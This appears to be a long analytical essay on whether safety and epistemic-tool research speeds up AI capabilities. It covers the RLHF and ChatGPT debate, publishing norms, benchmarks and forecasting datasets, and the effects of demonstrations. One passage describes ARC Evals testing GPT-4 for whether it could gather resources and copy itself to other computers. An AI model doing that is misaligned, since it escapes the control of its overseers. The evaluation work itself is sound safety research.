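Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano's post appeared, thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into AI, so even a modest delay would have mattered. Between GPT-3's release in mid-2020 and ChatGPT's in November 2022, Habryka said, the only other lab to set up RLHF was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff. He overlooked DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out. But Sparrow's team included Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models with RLHF, so DeepMind's use of it wasn't an independent discovery either.

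Habryka also recalled Christiano telling him, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to make models much easier to sell. If it did, Christiano reasoned, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. Habryka allowed that he might have the details wrong. This reasoning treats AI research as an efficient market, in which nobody overlooks an obvious profit. But Christiano himself thought the field persistently favoured clever ideas over spending more money on larger models. If companies could miss the value of larger models, they could also miss the value of RLHF. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* accepts that something like RLHF would perhaps have arrived eventually, but warns researchers not to assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone.

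Habryka also said that people who defended RLHF before ChatGPT had often argued that the work mattered because it might not happen otherwise. In his view, they can't also say that it did no harm because it was bound to happen.

Christiano replied that somebody would certainly have done it. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good without Christiano. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up AI. Christiano doubted this and thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

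*What just happened?*, a 2026 post by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives Habryka some support. It traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a model that Schulman's group trained to search the web and answer questions. The post's author remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as a safety project because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about safety joined it for such reasons. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to the author as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT was epistemic AI by any reasonable definition, so it is an unusually close precedent for the projects the reply is meant to defend. Although the account relies on memory and one unnamed colleague, its author was at OpenAI at the time.

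The defence that someone else would have developed a technique anyway is weaker if the people most likely to develop it next are also safety researchers, because the same worry that might have stopped Christiano might have stopped them.

### Evidence on how much RLHF mattered

Both sides tried to settle the question by comparing models with and without RLHF. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI warned that its models could also differ in their training data. The first model had also learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so the comparison doesn't show how well a company would have done without human ratings. Average scores on ordinary tasks also reveal little about how a chatbot responds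 when thousands of people try to make it say something appalling, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release it.

Habryka's example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, known by its internal name, Sydney. It became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. An outside researcher inferred that Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 with supervised fine-tuning and little or no RLHF, and later reported that this was correct. Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. But Microsoft had built Sydney in a hurry and connected it to live search results, which soon included articles about Sydney's own strange behaviour. Christiano noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had RLHF. He took this as a sign of poor fine-tuning.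 Habryka agreed that this was plausible, but was sceptical enough to suggest a bet.

*What just happened?* also cites OpenAI's own tests, in which people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. According to the post, the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result is strong evidence against the claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows only that training a model to follow instructions helps. Either way, the test somewhat favours RLHF, because it measured which answers people liked, and RLHF trains a model to produce such answers.

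Google and Meta were also using RLHF by mid-2023, but by then they had ChatGPT's example to follow, as DeepSeek later had o1's. The evidence suggests that RLHF mattered more to ChatGPT than Christiano allowed, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT would otherwise have arrived years later. A delay of several months to two years seems a reasonable estimate, and that is long enough to undermine any claim that RLHF's effect on ChatGPT was negligible.

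Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang of unused capability. He similarly preferred the first dangerous training runs to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since that leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending. *What just happened?* objects that this argument always needs some other bottleneck to slow progress later. Safety researchers have used the argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and more public awareness of what AI can do, and if all of these speed up, little is left to slow progress. Chip supply was the strongest candidate for this bottleneck, but many of the same researchers now expect that AI could improve its own software very quickly without more chips.

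The two sides are closer on GPT-3. Christiano thought that safety-minded people had probably sped up AI mostly by helping to train large language models, especially GPT-3. They did this deliberately, so he didn't count it as a spillover from safety research. But training these models is hard to separate from safety research. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-3, justified larger models partly by arguing that safety research needed them. A safety project can therefore speed up AI by giving people a reason to build larger models, even if nobody uses the project's results.

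### Whether to stop publishing

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake drew a much more general conclusion, that people should stop publishing ideas and research about AI altogether. Leake wanted alignment researchers to share their work privately with people they trust, or keep it to themselves if they had no safe way to share it. Leake thought almost any published insight would help capabilities more than alignment, because far more people work on capabilities and alignment is the harder problem. Publishing such work was harmful, Leake argued, even if the effect was small.

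Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered with simple arithmetic. Suppose there are at least ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, both groups are equally able, and safety research would be half as productive if safety researchers stopped publishing. If every safety researcher instead switched to working on capabilities full time, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. Stopping publication would therefore be worthwhile only if safety researchers were much better at advancing capabilities by accident than capabilities researchers are on purpose.

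This is a good argument against a general ban, but it doesn't show that spillovers are negligible. A 10% speed-up would take more than a month off every year, and even Christiano's 1% would take off three or four days. The 50% is also only an assumption, and a good system for sharing work privately would reduce it. Someone raised RLHF as a counterexample, arguing that it had helped turn odd text predictors into a product millions of people wanted. Greenblatt doubted that RLHF had mattered that much, but agreed that an exceptional technique could break the rule. A team can't work out from an average over the whole field whether its own project is an exception.

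Other commenters thought Leake overestimated how useful an idea is on its own. They argued that capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can test, and mostly ignore new ones unless a respected colleague or a convincing experiment supports them. On this view, publishing an essay about how models might reason better is nearly harmless, but publishing a tested technique that makes training cheaper calls for caution.

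Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, provides an example of a published idea that influenced later model design. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later that year, academic researchers used this work in designing H3, a model that handles long texts with less computation. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation a standard transformer needs to compare its words with one another, but only slightly more than doubles it with H3's method. No leading model used H3 in 2023, but Mamba, a later design that borrowed from it, has since gone into open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anthropic's paper deserves only a little of the credit, since H3 drew mainly on other research, but anyone who had measured the spillover after a year would have found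 none.

In 2023, some interpretability researchers proposed a compromise in which authors would show work with obvious uses for capabilities to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. They warned that a few findings probably account for most of the field's effect on capabilities, so a run of harmless papers is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless. They also suspected that interpretability had helped capabilities so little because it wasn't yet good enough to help with anything, including safety.

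By 2025 some safety researchers wanted companies to find their techniques profitable. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argued that developers in several countries were now at the frontier and that the world is only as safe as its least safe model. Safety techniques therefore have to be good enough to give a company a competitive advantage, or some developers won't adopt them. Researchers who follow this strategy have to publish and accept that safer products may also attract more customers and investment.

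### Predicting a spillover

One proposed test is whether a technique improves general skills, as measured by broad benchmarks. The safety researcher who suggested it to Christiano divided truthfulness into three parts. Accuracy (having correct beliefs) counts as a capability, while calibration (having the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting those beliefs faithfully) count as safety. A team building a forecaster could use this division to separate riskier work, such as training a model to find better evidence, from safer work, such as training it to admit uncertainty.

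Christiano thought this missed an important route. Companies were reluctant to release models that gave confident but false answers, so research on honesty could be worth a lot of money even if a model learned nothing new from it. RLHF is a good example, although he didn't think it had mattered much commercially. It seems to have improved scores on ordinary tasks only modestly, but it helped make a chatbot that a company could release to the public. A team should therefore ask what keeps customers from using current models, as well as what would raise the models' scores. Many customers hold back because they can't trust a model's answers, which is the problem epistemic tools are meant to solve.

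It is also hard to guess which part of a project other people will want. Web search made WebGPT an epistemic tool, but OpenAI left search out of ChatGPT because it was unreliable. The company kept the question-and-answer format, the RLHF training and much of the code.

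## Datasets, benchmarks and methods that companies might not have made

Premise 3, that a project supplies little that frontier developers lack, is easy to defend for an interface, because a developer can't train a model on one. It is harder to defend for a dataset, a benchmark or a training method, which a developer can use to improve a general model while ignoring the tool it came from.

### How datasets and benchmarks speed up AI

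A dataset gives a model examples to learn from. A benchmark gives developers a target and a way to tell which of two methods works better. If a program can score the answers, developers can also turn the tasks into a reinforcement learning environment, which gives a model a task, lets it act and returns a score. In a forecasting environment, the model might search old news and state a probability, and its score would depend on what happened next.

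ImageNet is the classic example of an outside group changing what companies worked on. Fei-Fei Li's academic group presented this collection of millions of labelled photographs in 2009. A yearly contest began in 2010, in which programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph showed. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Google bought the Toronto team's start-up a few months later. It won the contest in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%, and Microsoft won in 2015 with 3.6%. The large companies had plenty of photographs, but none had published a labelled collection on which everyone could compare methods. It is less clear how much time ImageNet saved, since neural networks were already beating older methods at speech recognition by 2012.

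SWE-bench did something similar for programming. A Princeton-led team released it in October 2023, with 2,294 problems that people had reported in open-source software. A model has to fix each problem, and the software's own tests check the fix. The best model at first, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that professional programmers had checked. Anthropic's best score on this easier subset rose from 49% in October 2024 to 80.9% in November 2025, and by then AI developers routinely quoted their scores when they launched a model. Meanwhile, other academics used the same method to build SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training models as well as testing them.

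OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks it checked, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data. Companies would certainly have built coding agents without SWE-bench, because programmers pay for them. But OpenAI made Verified by repairing an academic benchmark instead of starting afresh, which suggests the academics had saved it some work.

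### Forecasting questions made from news

Finnveden, writing for Forethought in August 2024, wanted AI systems to write and resolve forecasting questions automatically, but worried that models might not be quite good enough yet. Sixteen months later, Chandak, Goel and colleagues published OpenForesight, a large dataset made this way, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025).

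The team started with 248,321 news articles. One open-weight model wrote up to three questions about each article, such as who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by a certain date. Another discarded faulty questions, picked the best one from each article and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 questions, or 7% of those the first model had written. The team used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters, then tested it on 302 questions about later events. The trained model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times as large.

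*Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, says that training directly on the unfiltered questions makes a model worse. In one comparison, a model learned more from 10,000 fully filtered questions than from 30,000 from which the team had only removed leaked answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out another problem: yes-or-no questions written from news articles tend to be about things that happened, often in such detail that a sensible forecaster would have said no beforehand. A model can learn to exploit this without learning to forecast. OpenForesight mostly avoids the problem because its questions ask for a name or a place.

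The dataset cost about $3,000 to make, including the test questions. The final training run took about 1,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and all the experiments together took about 20,000. At an illustrative $3 an hour, that is $3,000 for the final run and $60,000 for all the experiments. A team that follows the published recipe can skip most of the experiments, so the recipe is worth more to a competitor than the questions. The questions also go out of date, because newer models have been trained on text about the events they cover. But $60,000 is a trivial sum for a frontier developer, so the recipe would mainly save it some of its researchers' time.

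A company would very probably have made something like OpenForesight anyway. Chandak and colleagues cite another group that was already trying to generate questions automatically from daily news in 2024. Amazon is also interested. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that Ye worked on during an internship there, with six co-authors from the company. It trains a model to search for evidence itself and to forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 training tasks. On new events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731, barely better than the 0.771 for giving every outcome the same probability, to 0.626. These scores aren't comparable with those on ForecastBench, because the questions often have more than two possible outcomes.

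Ye and colleagues trained the model in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which offers replayable past events for both testing and training. A team that builds such a system can't reasonably call it just a measuring instrument.

The new methods in this work draw heavily on general AI research. For example, Chandak and colleagues reward a model both for answering correctly and for stating the right probability. When they rewarded only the probability, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. They added this reward themselves, but the rest came from a paper about teaching models to reason about uncertainty in other subjects. Chandak and colleagues and Ye and colleagues also both leave out a step in a standard training method that divides rewards by how much they vary. Chandak and colleagues did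 this to make training more stable, while Ye and colleagues argue that the step can distort the probabilities a model reports. Researchers working on a different training problem had already dropped the same step. Frontier developers therefore had little to learn from either change.

### Models that have read only old text

If a model is trained only on text from before a certain date, researchers can check its forecasts of later events at once. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text written up to 1913, and tests it and several similar models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events after its cutoff date, later text has leaked into its training data. Failing to recall them is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since a weak model might fail on both.

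Companies have little reason to build such models, since few customers want an assistant that doesn't know about antibiotics. This gap in knowledge also makes the models a poor starting point for a frontier model. They are therefore a good example of a contribution that companies might never have made and that would do little to speed up those companies' progress.

A related idea could have more effect. Finnveden suggested training a model on text in chronological order, so that one training run would produce versions with many different cutoff dates. A company would have to choose this before starting an expensive run, so someone would first need to show in small trials that it does no harm. But Finnveden also wondered whether it might make models more capable, because a model that is constantly trained on new events can't rely as much on memory. If the trials showed that, the team running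 them would have found a better way to train any language model. The team should decide before starting the trials what it would do with such a result.

### Expert judgements where nobody can check the answer

Experts scored the quality of 1,461 arguments for the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Ordinary text doesn't contain such scores, but a company might well have paid for similar ones. If three experts each spent half an hour on every argument and charged $150 an hour, the scores would cost about $330,000, which a frontier developer could afford far more easily than a small charity could.

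Knowledge of which experts to ask is harder to buy. A company can check a programmer's work by running the code, but it has no such test for a philosopher's work, and experts who agree may share a mistake. A team that found a reliable way to choose experts, or to tell a sound argument from one that merely pleases the experts, would give developers something they lack for the kind of reasoning they find hardest to train.

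### Whether narrow training improves other skills

A forecasting dataset would do little to bring dangerous AI closer if it made models better only at forecasting. Several recent experiments have trained models on one kind of task and tested them on others.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that bears directly on reasoning without checkable answers. They used the same procedure to train copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics and rewarded it when its final answer was correct. They trained another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model trained on human preferences to score its replies without being given any correct answers.

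| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training the model on conversation improved its mathematics and programming almost as much as training it on mathematics did. Reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 26.6% to 20%, so the improvement wasn't only in how the model presented its answers. Training on expert judgements of arguments could plausibly have a similar effect.

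But these results also support the reply. If mathematics and conversation give nearly the same improvement in programming, a developer doesn't need any particular dataset to get that improvement. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks. Their model also had none of the later training that every frontier model gets, so one more dataset would probably add much less to a frontier model.

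Other experiments had more mixed results. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically scored puzzles, training a small model on games improved its algebra by 21.8%, though it remained poor at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that logic puzzles often helped with mathematics, but training on a single puzzle dataset often made models worse at programming. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, while training on other subjects left it at roughly 30%.

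The same data can have opposite effects on different models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

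Cheng and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes it favour the strategies that worked on the training problems. It will do better on a new task if those strategies also work there, and worse if the task needs a strategy it now rarely uses. They found that the average number of distinct strategies in the Qwen model's answers to each of 240 questions fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. This fits their explanation, although 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

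There is good evidence that calibration learned from forecasting transfers to other tasks. After training on OpenForesight, models gave more accurate confidence levels on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. Chandak and colleagues suggest using this to reduce invented answers, for example by having a model say "I do not know" when its confidence is below 10%. This could make a model easier to sell without teaching it anything new, as Christiano said of research on honesty.

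### Whether a narrow method has a general mechanism behind it

People can reuse a method for other purposes even when the skill it teaches doesn't transfer to other tasks. One critic of work on safety-relevant capabilities argues that a seemingly narrow way of drawing out a skill often relies on a more general mechanism. For example, asking a model to think step by step looked harmless, but the idea led towards reasoning models. A technique that made models better at philosophy might also make them better at deciding which AI experiments to run, since both involve messy problems without clear answers.

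The critic would reconsider if someone showed that they had improved a narrow skill in a language model without using a method that would also work in other areas. The 97% score on the logic test doesn't meet this condition because, although the skill was narrow, the researchers taught it with reinforcement learning, which works on almost anything a program can score.

However, a general mechanism speeds up AI only if developers don't already have it. They learn very little from seeing ordinary reinforcement learning applied to forecasting questions. The objection is much stronger against a new way to get a reliable training signal from questions whose answers nobody can check, because developers could use it throughout AI research.

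The critic also notices a tension in how people defend such projects. Defenders say that messy reasoning is easy to improve because the big companies neglect it, but also that their work won't speed AI up because those companies have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims could be true if messy reasoning had little to do with general capability, but the two are closely related.

### What companies can buy

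Frontier developers no longer depend on academics for most of their training tasks. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that developers pay start-ups to build copies of programs such as Excel and Salesforce for models to practise in. One of these start-ups, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million.

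Companies buy expert judgement too. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and researchers to assess models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article, gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Nobody has published how much of this goes on environments. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more Chinese customers.

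Companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on data, so a small team's few thousand ordinary tasks can hardly matter. But the companies don't always get good data for their money. Huxiu reports that developers have started measuring whether the data they buy improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. A well-designed way to teach judgement could therefore still be valuable to them.

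### Private test sets and licences

A team that wants to measure a skill without helping others train it can keep its questions and answers private and run the tests itself, or share them under a licence that allows testing but forbids training. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench released by the data company Scale AI in 2025, combined both approaches. It took its public tasks from software whose licences make commercial reuse legally awkward, and kept other tasks private.

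These measures offer incomplete protection. Testing a model on a company's own servers reveals the questions to the company, and licence violations in a secret training run are hard to prove. A company that funds a benchmark may also get to see the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems released in 2024, and had access to most of the problems and solutions, although the makers kept some back.

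Even if a team keeps its benchmark questions completely secret, a developer can read how the team made them and hire people to make more. The developer can also use the private benchmark as a target, since published scores show whether a new method works. To prevent this, the team could also withhold how it made the questions, or give scores only to the people who need them. But then outsiders can't check whether the benchmark is any good, which is a serious problem for a project that is trying to help people judge what to trust.

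### Telling replaceable contributions from the rest

A team can sort its own work by asking:

- **Could a developer buy it?** Resolved questions, routine expert ratings and copies of office software are all replaceable. A reliable way to tell which experts are right about philosophy isn't yet for sale.
- **How many failures does the recipe save?** If the first sensible attempt works, others will get there quickly. If the team tried fifty things and one worked, publishing that one could save a competitor months, even if the final dataset was cheap.
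- **Have people with other aims found the same method?** If they have, as with the change to how reward scores are scaled, developers probably know about it already.
- **Would ordinary data give the same wider gains?** The team can train one copy of a model on its own data and another on the same amount of standard mathematics or conversation data, then compare them on unrelated tasks. It should try this on more than one kind of model. Only the extra improvement from its own data counts against premise 3.
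- **Would developers want it if it worked?** A model that stops at 1913 may be irreplaceable to historians and useless to OpenAI. A training signal for questions without answers would be valuable to both, so a team that finds one can't rely on premise 3.

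## Demonstrations that draw investment and attention

A project can speed up AI just by showing that something works, even if it gives developers no technique, dataset or benchmark. Premise 4 is that a project changes little besides what it supplies directly. The most obvious way this could be false is that a success attracts money and attention.

### How a demonstration differs from a method

Suppose a company has ten ideas for giving a model a new skill. Each takes a month to test, and only one works. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. If a rival announces which idea worked, the company needs one month, even if the rival shares no code or data. If the rival announces only that the skill is possible, the company has a reason to keep going after the third failure, when it might otherwise have given up. OpenAI gave its rivals both kinds of help when it announced o1.

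Investors usually can't judge a method, but they can see that a product works and that people want it. Their reaction depends on how far the product exceeds their expectations, so a demonstration of something researchers have known for a year can still bring in a lot of money. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. Most investors didn't know how good chatbots had become until ChatGPT came out that November.

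### ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the largest demonstration so far. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and the bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano at first called this totally unreasonable. He thought people were crediting so many separate causes with huge effects that their total far exceeded the actual variation in AI investment. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed, since it added up effect sizes when it should have added up variances. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could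 each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

The two also meant different things by investment. Habryka counted internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft, which brought his total for 2023 to $200–500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of $10 billion on that definition, since it is only 2–5% of the total. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, and a single-year increase by less than a week. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he thought withholding it would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks.

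Habryka thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted would speed up general AI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the money went to companies trying to build it. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka himself estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra investment to attract more, and partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer. He also worried that governments would find AI harder to regulate once both Microsoft and Google were committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation that burdens their smaller rivals.

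### What the later investment figures suggest

Investment in AI start-ups shifted towards generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) before the total grew. Stanford University's AI Index found that private investment in AI fell from about $103 billion in 2022 to $96 billion in 2023, while the part that went to generative AI rose about eightfold, to $25 billion. This supports Habryka's view that the kind of investment matters as well as the total. Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips and equipment tripled, from $15 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year.

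The largest companies took longer to respond. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together made capital investments of roughly $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, then $230 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025. Much of the increase went on data centres for AI.

ChatGPT didn't cause all of this. Christiano thought people would have realised how good language models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out 104 days later. That would mean ChatGPT brought the boom forward by about 15 weeks. Bringing the four companies' spending forward by that much would have added about $23 billion in 2024 (104/365 of the $80 billion annual increase) and about $48 billion in 2025. So even if Christiano was right, Habryka's figure of $10 billion was probably too low.

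Those sums are 10–12% of what the four companies invested in each year. At Christiano's rate of one or two weeks for each 2–5%, they would bring general AI forward by four to six weeks. The estimate is crude because it treats all the extra capital investment as AI spending and assumes that twice the money has twice the effect. It also depends on the 104 days. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 without causing a boom, and GPT-4 might have drawn less attention if a free chatbot hadn't come first. If the boom would otherwise have started a year later, Habryka's 8–16 weeks could be too low as well.

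The most influential AI product ever released plausibly brought general AI forward by a few weeks to a few months. Nearly any epistemic tool will attract far less money than that product did. Suppose a new forecaster brings an extra $100 million into AI in a year when companies are spending $500 billion, or 0.02% of the total. If the effect scales down proportionally from Christiano's "less than one week" for 2%, the extra money would bring general AI forward by less than two hours, or about eight hours with Habryka's highest multiplier. Two hours for each of the 5,000 people in the earlier example adds up to a little over one person-year of preparation.

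### DeepSeek's R1

A demonstration can also frighten investors, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost only about $5.6 million. On 27 January, when DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

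The companies buying the chips did not change their minds. Within two weeks of the fall in share prices, Alphabet said it would make about $75 billion in capital investments that year, and Amazon about $100 billion. Both had probably decided on most of this before R1, so the announcements aren't evidence that R1 increased their spending, but they do show that a fall in share prices need not slow AI down.

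R1 had clearer effects on what competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and said the company would bring forward some releases. OpenAI also began showing users more of its models' reasoning. In February, the Chinese company Alibaba announced it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. Alibaba already had strong models and may have been planning this anyway, but R1 had just convinced many investors and officials that Chinese companies could compete at the frontier.

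DeepSeek demonstrated R1's capabilities and published its training method together, so nobody can say how much of the reaction each caused. The share prices responded to the news of a cheap, strong model, and that news would have been much the same if DeepSeek had kept the method secret.

### AutoGPT and the safety evaluation

A safety project can also draw attention to a capability by testing for it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a report on the model's risks. The card described a test by ARC Evals, now called METR. The testers had put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and pass tasks to copies of itself. They found that it could not effectively gather resources and copy itself to other computers.

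Sixteen days later, Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT, free software that put GPT-4 in a similar loop so it could pursue a goal by itself. It quickly became very popular. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that the system card had inspired Auto-GPT, but thought this had probably made no more than a few weeks' difference because many people were already building similar programs.

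The second part of that claim has better support than the first. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces a similar program, BabyAGI, to a different source. It appeared within weeks of Auto-GPT. Its creator, the Seattle investor Yohei Nakajima, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a whole company. Nakajima described himself as mainly an investor and was new to GitHub, the website where programmers share code. By then, according to Kahn, the start-ups Adept and Inflection had already raised $415 million and $225 million to build AI assistants. The idea would not have stayed hidden for long, because an amateur could reach it by another route and investors were already funding it.

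Christiano, who ran ARC Evals' parent organisation, thought more results from such evaluations should be published. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He argued that the people who build models already know roughly what the models can do, so publishing mostly informs everyone else, including governments. In 2023, before funding better tests of what models can do, Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people working on AI risk a similar question. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were at least leaning in favour and one was leaning against. A critic noted that the survey wasn't anonymous and that the person running it had a lot of influence over funding in the field, so some respondents may have been reluctant to object.

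### The overhang argument

Some people think an early demonstration does good even if it attracts investment, because it uses up an overhang of unused capability. They argue that the longer an overhang lasts, the more suddenly AI will improve once someone notices it. If people learn early what models can do, they invest sooner and use up the easy improvements, so progress is slower later, when AI is more dangerous.

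Christiano applied this to agents like Auto-GPT. If companies spent billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, a little extra spending on agents could later cause a large jump in capabilities. He guessed that each day of acceleration from improving agents in 2023 would be offset by half a day of slowdown later, but was open to anything from zero to 0.9 days. He also noted that this can't be true of AI progress as a whole, because if every input to AI advances by one day, general AI arrives one day sooner with no later slowdown. Some kinds of progress, such as better chips, must therefore speed up later progress to balance those that slow it.

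A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* thought that closing an overhang is obviously good only under two conditions:

1. Someone is almost certain to close it eventually.
2. Closing it early has no effect on later progress. Nobody invests more because of the impressive results, nobody learns anything useful for the next advance by having the capability longer, and the overhang isn't the only thing standing between the world and dangerous AI.

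The commenter imagined a button that makes half of all the remaining research happen at once, followed by a halt until the rest of the world caught up. Pressing it would give people years to study more advanced models without bringing the end any closer. Real demonstrations aren't followed by a halt. They attract attention, and people invest more when they are impressed, which violates the second condition. The overhang argument therefore fits an improvement that attracts little attention better than one that attracts a lot, although the benefits of a demonstration could still outweigh the acceleration.

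*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post from August 2023, makes a related objection to people who oppose pausing AI because of overhangs. They expect a pause to speed up later progress by more than it slows progress now, which is possible but needs good evidence. For a pause to lose time overall, AI progress would have to catch up within months, or perhaps a year. The post argues that this is unlikely because a pause would also reduce demand for chips, investment in research and the number of people entering the field.

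One commenter disagreed, estimating that after a three-year pause in the largest training runs, the next large model might use about 32,000 times as much effective computation. A given sum might buy 64 times as much computing power, better algorithms might multiply that by another 64, and companies might spend eight times as much. The post's author replied that chips would improve more slowly if chip makers' biggest customers stopped buying. Other commenters thought demand would hold up because companies would still need chips to run existing models.

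The growth in Nvidia's sales after ChatGPT supports one of the author's points, that demand for AI chips depends heavily on what people think AI can do. Without ChatGPT, the world would probably have built fewer chips, leaving less hardware available for a later breakthrough. An early demonstration can therefore increase the hardware overhang while reducing another kind of overhang.

The best case for early demonstrations is that they also prompt governments to act. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. But progress has hardly slowed since then, and it sped up in 2026. Nobody knows how fast it would have been otherwise, but this is not the pattern one would expect from the overhang argument.

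### When the aim is to attract investment

Some epistemic projects are meant to get others to invest more. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, distinguishes between building better tools directly and producing demonstrations that persuade others to prepare. Finnveden wants demonstrations to impress frontier developers and governments as early as possible, because these groups will make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, and developers will have the best models to build tools with. A good demonstration might also lead outsiders to demand more transparency from AI companies, or to find their own ways to check what an AI tells them.

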